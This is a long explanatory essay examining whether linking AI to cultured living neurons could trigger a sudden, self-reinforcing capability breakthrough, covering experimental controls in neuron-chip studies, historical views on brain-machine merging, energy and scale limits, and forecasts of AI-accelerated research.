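Anyone who tries 1,296 settings will find some that look good by luck. Suppose that no setting has any effect and that scores vary by chance around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of the 1,296 would probably score between 16 and 17. If the researchers ran that setting again, they should expect it to score 10. If a useless setting had a 1% chance of passing a test, about 13 of the 1,296 would pass.

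That number is close to the 12 settings that Zhou and colleagues ended up with, but this is a coincidence, because their settings also had to succeed in a second stage with different cultures. If a useless setting also had a 1% chance of passing an independent second test, the expected number of survivors from the original 1,296 would be only 0.13. Testing the shortlist on new cultures is therefore a strength of the study.

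Some risk remains because the second stage both identified the final 12 settings and supplied the scores for comparing them with the DQN. Zhou and colleagues also selected the best DQN results, trying about 9,500 configurations and comparing the same top percentage on each side. This is much fairer than comparing the best cultures with an average DQN, but it still favors whichever side varies more from run to run. A third round, with the 12 settings fixed in advance and new cultures, would show how much of the advantage remains.

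The same concern applies to the organoids on a smaller scale. If an organoid never kept the pole up for more than ten seconds in its first 15 minutes, Robbins and colleagues chose different neurons to receive the input and control the cart. This is a sensible way to find a working circuit, but the success rates therefore come from circuits that had already passed a test.

### Which part does the work

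Robbins and colleagues mention an experiment in which a hydrogel, a water-filled jelly with no cells, also appeared to learn when researchers connected it to Pong. Better scores are therefore weak evidence that neurons have learned unless the experimenters also test the setup without neurons.

Ablation, the method that showed which frequencies the grokking network relied on, provides such a check. To test the neurons in a hybrid, experimenters can run the same software on a chip that holds only the medium the cells normally grow in, without the cells. If the machine still plays well, the electronics must be responsible. They can also scramble the decoding, for example by treating activity in the "left" region as a command to go forward. If performance doesn't change, the decoder was not getting useful information from where the neurons fired.

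Zhou and colleagues used both checks in the navigation study. They measured how often the decoded action was correct for the sensor reading. Guessing would be correct a third of the time.

| | Correct actions, episode 1 | Correct actions, episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of settings | 39.3% | 52.8% |
| The same recordings with scrambled decoding | 32.1% | 29.4% |
| Worst 1% of settings | 21.4% | 15.9% |
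| Cell-free medium | 6.6% | 9.3% |

The medium alone scored far below chance, so pulses leaking through the liquid did not produce the right answers. This is good evidence that the cells were necessary, but weaker evidence that they learned, because neurons firing at random would have been right about 33% of the time.

The scrambled decoding is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhou and colleagues reinterpreted the recordings of the best runs, using the five wrong ways of matching three regions to three actions, and averaged the results. They did not run new games with a scrambled decoder. Whichever region is busiest, exactly two of the six possible matchings turn it into the correct action, so the six success rates must add up to 200%. If the true matching scores 52.8%, the other five must average (200 − 52.8)/5 = 29.4%, which is the published figure. The average would also have fallen below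 a third if the best runs had merely been lucky.

In one of the wrong matchings, Zhou and colleagues swapped left and right but kept forward unchanged. The success rate still rose, from 33.4% to 40.8%, which they attribute to the cultures having mainly learned when to move forward. A more demanding test would scramble the decoder while a living culture was playing and keep giving the culture feedback. Performance should drop at once, then recover if the neurons can learn the task.

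Other features of the study make some learning likely. All the input electrodes pulsed at the same rate, and in the second stage they lay at equal distances from the three output regions, so the chip had no built-in link between a particular pulse rate and the correct region. The rate of correct actions also rose over time. Among the best 10% of settings, a broader group that depends less on a few lucky runs, it rose from 35.5% to 42.0%. Selecting high scores would raise the rate in all five episodes, but it wouldn't obviously raise it more in the last than in the first. Unlike the DishBrain study, this one had no living cultures that played without feedback, so it gives less evidence about what caused the change.

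The question is harder to answer when the decoder can learn. In February 2026, a developer demonstrated a hybrid of living neurons and software that played the 1993 shooting game Doom. The hybrid reportedly did better than the learning algorithm alone, which seems to show that the neurons helped. But the developer also wrote that his decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a game-playing network that chooses the action. A decoder that does this is itself learning to play the game.

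The neurons could then be doing little more than carrying a signal, like a wire. If their firing reliably reflects which electrodes have just pulsed, information about the game passes through them to the decoder, which can learn the right response to each pattern. An encoder that learns could also choose a good move and send it through the neurons as a signal that is easy to decode. In both cases the machine would stop working if the cells died, even though the software had learned everything needed to play the game.

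Beating the algorithm alone doesn't rule this out, because adding neurons also adds an encoder, a decoder and noise, and a little randomness can help a learning program discover better moves. Suppose the algorithm alone scores 100 and the hybrid scores 120. If the developer replaced the neurons with random spikes, retrained the encoder and decoder, and got 118, the living cells would account for at most 2 of the 20 extra points. If the score fell to 90, the case for the neurons would be much stronger. The developer could also replace the neurons with a direct copy of the input pulses, to test whether passing the signal through unchanged works as well.

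A hobby project from 2026 comes closer to the machine in the scenario, because it linked living neurons to a small language model. The account comes from the developer, and no test of whether the neurons made the model more capable appears to have been published. The developer could run a simple test by giving the model the same questions with the neurons connected, with their signals scrambled and with random numbers in their place, then comparing the answers. Random numbers can also influence a language model's output, so until someone runs such a test, the project shows only that neurons can do so too.

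## Whether joining an AI to brain tissue could cause a breakthrough

People use "merging AI with a brain" to describe several arrangements, including linking a language model to a dish of neurons. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven overlapping terms for computing that uses or imitates biology. Four arrangements matter here, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

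### Four things called merging

A neural culture on a chip has at most about a million cells, which form their network in the dish. An implant connects a computer to a living person's brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and a lifetime of learning. A person and an AI can also work as one system through a screen and keyboard, without surgery. Programmers can also write software that copies a principle learned from neurons, in which case the machine contains no living cells.

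The scenario is about neurons grown on a chip. An implant that lets a paralysed patient speak relies on a brain that already knew how to speak, so its success doesn't show that a dish of neurons could add anything to an AI. Software that successfully imitates the brain is evidence that the tissue isn't needed. People working with AI are already speeding up AI research, which makes this the only one of the four arrangements known to affect the self-improvement loop.

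### Vinge, Kurzweil and Bostrom on joining brains to machines

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: a computer that becomes "awake", a large network that becomes awake together with its users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human mind. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building an AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Most of his proposals were modest, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

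He was cautious about direct links to the brain. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would help some stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second but would require placing an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding a fast channel to those the brain already has would be much harder. He doubted that inserting a grid of electrodes into a fully developed brain would work, so he suggested animal experiments in which the grid is present while the embryo's brain develops.

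Two of Vinge's remarks come close to this scenario. He proposed "composite systems that rely on biological life" for guidance, or for features that engineers don't yet understand well enough to build in hardware. He also expected the event that triggers the Singularity to surprise even the researchers responsible, who might believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". But he didn't suggest that a composite system would cause the surprise.

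The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives merging a much larger role. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that this will expand human intelligence about a millionfold by 2045. His forecast extends steady exponential trends in computing, so it doesn't depend on an unexpected insight.

Bostrom doubts that implants will lead to superintelligence. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an online discussion of his book, quotes long passages from it. He begins with the medical risks, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, attention and memory. Someone with a severe disability may accept such risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit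 to justify them, and a computer outside the body can provide most of the likely benefits.

His deeper objection is that the connection isn't the bottleneck. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits a second to a visual system that interprets them very well. Sending in more data would hardly speed up thought unless the rest of the brain improved as well, and a device that improved almost the whole brain would be a human-level AI that didn't need to be connected to a brain. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, adds his point that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so nobody could simply copy knowledge from one brain to another.

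Some readers in the online discussion thought this too pessimistic. One said that people take in information quickly but put out only a few bits a second, so reading signals from the brain would be the easier improvement. This reader expected hybrids to do best during a transitional period, when machines could imitate some parts of the brain but not others, and suggested that people with implants might be better at AI research. This is a reasonable argument for a temporary advantage. But when another reader objected that biology is bad at recursive self-improvement, the first reader agreed that the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking.

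Implants are also not yet aimed at raising intelligence. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on the next decade of AI-driven implants, focuses on restoring communication and control to people who cannot speak or move, and on treating disorders that drugs don't help.

### The strongest version of the argument

Nobody appears to have published a full argument that joining an AI to living tissue would cause a self-reinforcing breakthrough. The following argument is reconstructed from claims that different people have made separately.

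Its starting point is that brains are the only proof that general intelligence is possible. Hon Weng Chong, who co-founded Cortical Labs, told Fortune (2020) that "the only true AGI we know of is biological intelligence" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any task at least as well as people). He and his co-founder concluded that reaching human-level intelligence would take human neurons. Current AI already has more memory and speed than any person, so perhaps it lacks only the brain's way of learning. Supplying that one missing part could then improve everything at once. The argument needs five premises:

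1. Living neurons learn in a way that silicon does not.
2. A hybrid inherits this way of learning.
3. The benefit carries over from simple control tasks to research.
4. The gain comes suddenly.
5. The improved hybrid can use the gain to build a better one.

### What neurons have that chips lack

Neurons learn differently from the networks in current AI. A training program adjusts a language model's weights, whereas the connections in a culture of neurons change in response to the cells' own activity, and the same connections both store the effects of past activity and process new signals. A single neuron is also much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate one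 human neuron.

But the network did imitate the neuron, so the result shows that neurons take a lot of computation to simulate, not that silicon can't do what they do. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which Karl Friston co-wrote, goes further and argues that AGI may require computation that can't be separated from the physical material it runs on. That may be true, but no experiment with cultured neurons has found a task that they can learn and software can't. The premise is easier to defend if it is limited to neurons learning from fewer examples.

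The best evidence for that claim comes from whole brains. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) estimates that developers train a large language model on about ten trillion words, 100,000 times the roughly hundred million that a person encounters. Increasing scale has not closed this gap, which somewhat supports the view that scale alone won't reproduce biological learning.

However, Ganguli's explanations for the gap mostly concern things that a culture lacks. Adults choose what to teach children and in what order, and children also learn by experimenting. Their brains have a structure that evolved over 500 million years, and the cortex, cerebellum and other regions each learn by different rules. Patel and colleagues add that evolution gives brains a kind of "pre-training", such as an inborn ability to detect threats. A flat layer of neurons has no such regions and no teacher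 beyond a few patterns of pulses. It may still have some of the brain's efficiency, since cultures have beaten standard learning programs given the same small number of attempts. But the 100,000-fold figure describes people, and no culture has shown anything close to it.

### Energy

The argument from energy efficiency has the same weakness. Ganguli compares the brain's 20 watts with the tens of megawatts that training a language model can take, which is about a million times as much power. The gap in total energy is smaller. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, while a 100-day training run at 20 megawatts uses 48 million, or about 14,000 times as much. Unlike a brain, the trained model can then serve millions of people.

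Hybrids use energy far less efficiently than the brain. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives Cortical Labs' figures for its CL1 machine: about 800,000 neurons and 25 watts. At that rate, matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take 107,500 units and 2.7 megawatts, over 130,000 times the brain's power. Most of that power presumably goes to pumps and electronics, so larger machines might be much more efficient. Still, as Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026) point out in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, any claimed energy advantage has to account for the energy used to keep the cells alive and communicate with them. In October, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) noted that no published benchmark yet supported the energy claim.

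### How much tissue there is

In August 2026, NUS Medicine (2026), the medical school of the National University of Singapore, announced a prototype data centre it had built with Cortical Labs and a data-centre company. The prototype has one rack of 20 units, and Cortical Labs runs another 120 in Melbourne. The table compares these machines with a human brain, using 800,000 neurons per unit except where marked.

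| | Neurons | Human brain neurons for each one |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 800,000 | 107,500 |
| One unit, by Nexithon Technologies' figure | 200,000 | 430,000 |
| Singapore rack, 20 units | 16 million | 5,400 |
| Melbourne facility, 120 units | 96 million | 900 |

The rack's 16 million neurons are roughly as many as a frog has, according to IO+. But they are split among 20 separate dishes that can exchange signals only through electronics, rather than joined in one brain.

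The number of connections may matter more than the number of cells. Ganguli estimates that the human brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, or roughly a thousand per neuron. If a culture had the same number per neuron, one unit would have about 800 million synapses. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. The comparison is rough because a synapse may do more than a weight, but the tissue would have to be remarkably powerful for its size to transform a modern AI.

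To get more from its units, Cortical Labs has linked 15 of them into a system called HIVE, in which separate groups of neurons work on different parts of a problem (Edwards, 2026, *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*). Early experiments reportedly suggest that HIVE could outperform conventional AI on certain tasks. As with Pong, the result depends heavily on whether the systems are given equal attempts or equal time.

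Organoids pack their cells into three dimensions, but their growth is also limited. Most contain about 50,000 cells, according to *Organoid Intelligence*, an online article on the field, and the centre of a larger one dies because no blood vessels carry nutrients inwards.

Whether a hybrid can do something neither part could do alone is therefore an open question. Barros and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about such machines, call it "a hypothesis to be tested". They also use the term "biological-hybrid intelligence" only for systems in which the tissue and the AI adapt to each other. The navigation study doesn't qualify because its software stayed fixed during each trial.

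### From a grid game to research

Even if a hybrid learned efficiently, it would need to do so on problems that matter for AI research. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their approach works with richer, continuous input. Their cultures received one of three readings at each step and gave one of three responses. A choice among three options carries about 1.6 bits. With the settings that produced consistent learning, each step took at least six seconds including feedback, so the task information passing in each direction was at most about a quarter of a bit a second. At that rate, sending a page of 3,000 characters at the usual eight bits each would take more than a day.

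That figure reflects a simple game and is well below what the chip could carry. But faster input wouldn't be enough. Bostrom's objection to implants applies even more strongly here, because a culture has no visual or language system to make sense of the extra data.

Even if the AI handled the language and left only small decisions to the neurons, training them could take most of their working lives. For example, a language model might propose three experiments, and the culture would pick one and receive feedback on how it turned out. The cultures in the navigation study had 150 steps to learn. If each step were a day-long experiment, the same training would take five months, and IO+ reports that the neurons function for only about six months before they need replacing. They would also have to remember each result until the next day, and the cultures playing Pong showed no robust learning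 from one session to the next.

Quick experiments would make this less absurd, and a language model could summarise each choice in a form that suits the neurons. But then the software would do most of the analysis. The neurons would need to find a pattern in the summaries that ordinary statistics had missed, and nobody has shown them doing that.

The premise about suddenness has even less direct support. The best argument for it relies on Bostrom's idea of a missing component. If an AI is strong in every respect except learning from few examples, fixing that weakness could greatly improve it at once. But the tissue would have to help with most of what the AI does, and it communicates through a narrow channel. It is also slow, since neurons work in milliseconds and chips in nanoseconds. The AI would gain little if it rarely used the tissue, but constant use would leave it waiting nearly all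 the time.

### Growing the next generation

A self-improvement loop also requires each machine to help make a better one. Software is well suited to this because developers can copy it. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton on machines whose learning works only on one particular piece of hardware, so the computation "dies with the hardware". A neuron culture has the same limitation because its learning lies in the state of its cells and synapses, which electrodes cannot read out in full or write into another dish.

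A company that wanted a thousand trained cultures would therefore have to train each one separately. This is easy when training takes half an hour, as it does for a simple game. If training took months, it would be a serious handicap, because AI companies gain much of their extra research labour by running many copies of one trained model. Zhou and colleagues did find that their best stimulation settings worked on other cultures, but those settings are part of the hybrid's software, which is the only part that passes easily to the next generation.

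Growing tissue also takes time. The neurons in the navigation study matured for about 90 days, so if every round of improvement needed fresh tissue, the loop could complete only four rounds a year. If each round doubled the hybrid's ability, it would be 16 times as capable after a year. A software loop that doubled its ability every month would be 4,096 times as capable. A minimum of 90 days per round would also prevent ability from growing to infinity in a finite time, however large the gain from each round.

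A laboratory could reduce the delay by starting a new batch every week, so that mature neurons were always available. This would work if all the improvements were in the software around the tissue. But a new mixture of cells, or a new way of growing them, would still take 90 days to test. A more capable AI might find ways to make neurons mature sooner, but it could not speed up their development at will. If the AI instead got most of its gains from software, it would have little reason to keep using the tissue.

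### Learning from the tissue

The argument is much stronger if an AI or its developers learn something from the neurons that they can write in software. Suppose an AI controls thousands of cultures, tries different patterns of stimulation and discovers the rule by which the neurons learn so quickly. Programmers find that the rule also works in an artificial network. That network can run on ordinary chips, so the size of the culture, its short life and the 90-day wait no longer matter.

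Ideas about neurons have led to better AI before. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield used an analogy with magnetism to build a mathematical model of how a network of neurons could recall a whole memory from part of it. As Ganguli explains, the model led to two kinds of network that were precursors of modern deep learning, and the Transformer is closely related to a modified version of Hopfield's model. Hopfield needed knowledge about neurons, but not a machine containing living ones. The practical benefits took decades to arrive, so even a deep idea of this kind need not cause a sudden jump.

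A new idea might spread faster today. Byrnes argues in *Foom and Doom 1* that once researchers understand in outline how the brain learns, they will be able to draw on some 100,000 existing papers about its details. Progress could then be quick because much of the follow-up work would already exist. His argument doesn't require the finished machine to contain neurons, and the discovery could come from studying animals or from mathematics. Neurons in a dish may even be a poor place to look if the discovery concerns how the brain's regions work together.

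Some companies are already trying to learn from neuron cultures. TBPN Digest's *Neurosurgeon grows living neurons on electrodes to make AI models faster* (2026) describes a start-up that has raised $25 million, developed a software adapter through its work with living neurons, and put that adapter into AI video systems.

In this version, it would be true that an AI connected to living brain tissue had an unexpected insight, but the tissue would have been what the AI was studying. Barros and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in medicine, in which an AI searches for a treatment by choosing which drugs to try on an organoid grown as a model of a patient's disease. The AI needs the organoid to find out how the tissue responds, but that doesn't mean the organoid makes the AI more intelligent.

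If the AI found a better learning rule this way, the rule would still work after the neurons were disconnected, and it would be just as valuable to a company that had never used living neurons. The discovery would be ordinary science, and its effect on later progress would depend on how many problems the rule made easier and whether it helped to find the next one. A rule that closed even a small part of the 100,000-fold gap in data could be extremely valuable, especially in fields where examples are scarce.

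## Why claims of a sudden breakthrough are hard to test

Nobody can fully describe such a learning rule in advance, because anyone who could would already have discovered it. The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument of this kind in *The Poverty of Historicism*, his book against theories that claim to foresee the course of history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) explains his reasoning that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, but no scientific method can predict that growth, since "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Nobody can therefore predict the course of history. Thomas Malthus, for example, forecast mass starvation from the farming methods of his time and couldn't allow for methods not yet invented.

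The same limit applies to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. An AI can't state its next insight in advance, because it would need to have had the insight already.

Popper allowed conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can predict unconditionally when the next eclipse will come, but only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. AI research is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can change when the conditions behind it change.

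A forecaster can estimate how often major insights come and what would follow from one. For example, someone could test the prediction that if an idea cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth, other companies that use it will see a similar reduction. But the claim that an AI will one day have an insight that transforms it can't be tested this way, because however long the insight fails to appear, it might still come later.

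### Forecasting the rate of insights

Suppose AI researchers had two major insights in the past ten years, say the Transformer and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which is a rate of 0.2 a year. If insights arrive independently at a steady average rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). At 0.2 a year, the chance over the next three years is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. If AI makes research ten times as fast and insights come ten times as often, the chance is 1 − e^(−6), which is over 99%.

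The assumption about the rate of insights accounts for almost all of the difference between an even chance and near certainty. A tenfold increase in research labour might not bring ten times as many insights. With λ at 0.3, the value used earlier to allow for fixed compute, it would only double the rate.

| Assumption | Insights per year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| The past rate continues | 0.2 | 45% |
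| Ten times the labour doubles the rate | 0.4 | 70% |
| Research and insights both speed up tenfold | 2 | 99.8% |

Even the past rate is uncertain, because it is based on only two events. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02 to 0.7 a year, which puts the chance of a major insight in the next three years between 7% and 89%. The count also depends on what qualifies as major. Including the Chinchilla finding would bring the count to three and the chance to 59%.

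These forecasts can at least be tested. The chance of going three years without a major insight is 55% at the old rate but only 0.25% at the tenfold rate, so such a gap would be strong evidence against the faster rate. But the forecasters would have to agree beforehand on what counts as major. They would also need a separate test for suddenness, because the Transformer was a major insight, yet most of its measured advantage took years to appear.

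### How the scale changes the shape of progress

Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on the units. Ord gives the example of chess ratings. A rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, 400 extra points multiply those odds by ten. If a program gains 100 points a year on an opponent that never improves, and no game ends in a draw, its rating rises steadily while its odds of winning grow tenfold every four years.

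| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same program, but the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won soon levels off. All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden, as it did with some of the "emergent" abilities of language models.

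Some scales reach infinity through ordinary progress. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures, which can also be counted in tasks. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once every 10 tasks on average. If its accuracy rises by one percentage point a month, the average number of tasks per failure is 20 after five months, 100 after nine and infinite after ten, when the system no longer fails. This curve fits the growth equation exactly, with p = 2, although in the tenth month the system only goes from 99% to 100% accuracy.

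Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which contained an infinite quantity at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from their choice of coordinates. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An infinite time horizon would mean that a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but the model might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does.

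If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm, so switching between them can't create or remove an infinite point. But switching to the logarithm can turn growth that is faster than exponential into growth that isn't. A claim that progress is "faster than exponential" therefore means little unless the scale is given.

### Why a finite record can't settle the question

A good scale still wouldn't show whether growth will become infinite, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels it hasn't reached. Suppose the speed of progress increases 15-fold as A rises from 100 to 1,000. Fitting dA/dt = kA^p to those two measurements gives p of about 1.18, and A then becomes infinite at a definite date. But the equation dA/dt = A ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, produces the same 15-fold increase. Under that equation, A grows faster than any exponential but never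 becomes infinite.

The opposite mistake is also possible, since weak returns now could be followed by stronger ones later. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. He thinks it would help to know how the exponent has been changing and how far generation times could fall.

Measurement error matters most near the threshold, where a small difference in the exponent decides the long-run result. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speed-up at Anthropic comes from different assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Outsiders can do little to narrow that range without the redacted evidence.

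The doubling time of AI models' time horizons can be more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With a doubling every 131 days, that would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which remains untested.

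### How the comparison settles the answer

People who can't measure the chance of a breakthrough directly often estimate it from similar cases. But AI resembles several kinds of case, which lead to different estimates.

| Comparison | What happened | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | Perhaps 4 technologies in 50 made a big jump | A sudden jump is unlikely |
| Economic growth | Growth sped up a few times, across whole economies | Progress may speed up, but for many developers at once |
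| Human evolution | Fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to science and spacecraft | A small change in design could be enough |
| Chain reactions | A reactor passed its threshold after one small adjustment | Change could be abrupt and hard to foresee |

Comparing AI with inventions assumes that it is one more tool, while comparing it with evolution assumes that it is a new kind of mind, and both assumptions are disputed. Suppose someone puts the chance of a jump at 8% if AI is like other inventions and, guessing from a single case, at 80% if it is like human evolution. Weighting the two comparisons equally gives an estimate of 44%, and giving inventions nine-tenths of the weight gives 15%. More data on inventions would improve the 8% but wouldn't help to choose the weights.

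Hanson and Yudkowsky had this problem even when they discussed the same event. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that farming was a turning point. He supposes that it matters to Hanson because the economy grew about a hundredfold, but it matters to Yudkowsky because it led to writing and to people who could spend their whole lives thinking about one subject. One reader complained that the two were still "talking past each other", and that Yudkowsky's story of Fermi's reactor established nothing Hanson would have denied. Another reader thought Hanson's method was no better, because he had drawn a rough line through several historical events, an enormous number of outcomes would fit it, and he could answer any failure by saying "just wait and see".

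Long debates have also failed to produce agreed tests because both sides expect much the same thing until the jump comes. Suppose a jump has a 10% chance each year under one theory and a 1% chance under another. The chance of five years without a jump is 59% under the first theory and 95% under the second, so seeing no jump in that time favours the second by a factor of only 1.6. Christiano's prediction about world output is much more precise, but it can't be settled until the economy is already growing extraordinarily fast, which would be too late to help anyone prepare.

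### Multiplying the probabilities

Another approach is to estimate the probability of each of the tissue, insight and loop claims, assuming the ones before it are true, and multiply the results. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| | Sceptical numbers | Sympathetic numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Living neurons add an important ability | 2% | 30% |
| An insight then makes capability jump | 5% | 40% |
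| The improved system then keeps improving itself | 20% | 60% |
| All three | 0.02% | 7.2% |

The results are 1 in 5,000 and about 1 in 14, a 360-fold difference. This gap is the product of smaller disagreements, since the estimates for the three steps differ by factors of 15, 8 and 3. Multiplying separate estimates shows where most of the disagreement lies, though it doesn't remove it. In this case, an experiment on what neurons add would be more useful than another argument about growth exponents.

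Critics object that long chains of steps make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of only 35%, and people rarely feel confident enough to write 99%. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver assumed even odds at each of six stages and gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he won. People may also forget that passing one stage often makes the next more likely. If three claims each have a 50% chance of being true but are always true or false together, the chance that all three are true is 50%, not 12.5%.

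Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. It includes leaving out other routes to the same result. Suppose the sceptic in the table also gives a 10% chance that software without living neurons will have an insight that makes its capability jump, and a 20% chance that a self-improvement loop then follows. The probability of that route is 2%, a hundred times that of the hybrid route. Someone worried about sudden self-improvement in general should include that route, along with loops that need no great insight.

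The extra routes don't make the hybrid scenario itself more likely. Each detail added to a story either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged, even though the detail can make the story feel more convincing.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, updates its estimates often enough to show what changes them. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens that year. By December 2025 the group had become more cautious, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model assumed smaller speed-ups from partial automation.

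The dates then moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but changed the forecasting method. The earlier forecasts had relied on METR's time horizon, although nobody knew what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. The new method also uses measures of how much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue it earns.

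The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

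METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest cause. Lifland and colleagues calculate from its figures that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, their most aggressive forecast put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. Such an unexpected result suggests that either their model or the measurement was wrong, and they mostly blame the model. But if the total speed-up were only 1.3, which METR considers possible, the same calculation would put the speed-up from AI alone at about 1.2.

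The group's methods also give different dates for the superhuman researcher. Its main model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, has a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically. He also reports that Christiano, who in 2018 argued for a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano's two views are compatible, since progress can be smooth and still very fast.

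Evidence that full automation is close isn't necessarily evidence that an explosion will follow. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage. They also count against the view that compute would hold back research almost immediately, though it could still do so later. They strengthen the case for the last stage only a little. Davidson therefore expects full automation much sooner than before, but is only moderately more confident in an explosion.

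Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In one model Tadepalli cites, doubling the growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

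Tadepalli also doubts researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, which ran as high as a twelvefold gain in an informal poll at Anthropic. Even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies they work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true effect is probably larger, but not by much.

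These revisions all concern the loop claim. They extend trends in how much AI helps with research and don't estimate the chance of one decisive insight, let alone one involving living neurons. The forecasts could also affect what they predict. McDonough points out that Marx's warnings about capitalism gave capitalists a chance to prevent the revolution he foresaw. Lifland and colleagues want AI developers to pause or slow down, and if their forecast persuades developers to do so, nobody will find out whether it was right.

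### Observations that would raise or lower belief

Generation times are among the most useful things to measure when testing the loop claim. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report them, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, and four generations take 8, 6, 4.5 and 3.4 months. Each takes about a quarter less time than the one before, so the loop is speeding up. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into 32 months. The shrinking times wouldn't prove this would happen, though, because they could level off at three months. Four generations of six months each would instead suggest steady exponential growth.

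Measuring gains at fixed compute would test the loop claim more directly. A company could hold constant a research team's size and its supply of chips for training and experiments, while letting the team use each new AI model as it arrived. If the team's progress kept accelerating, Tadepalli's explanation would not apply, and we should become more confident in the loop. We should become less confident if the team sped up once and then settled at a new pace.

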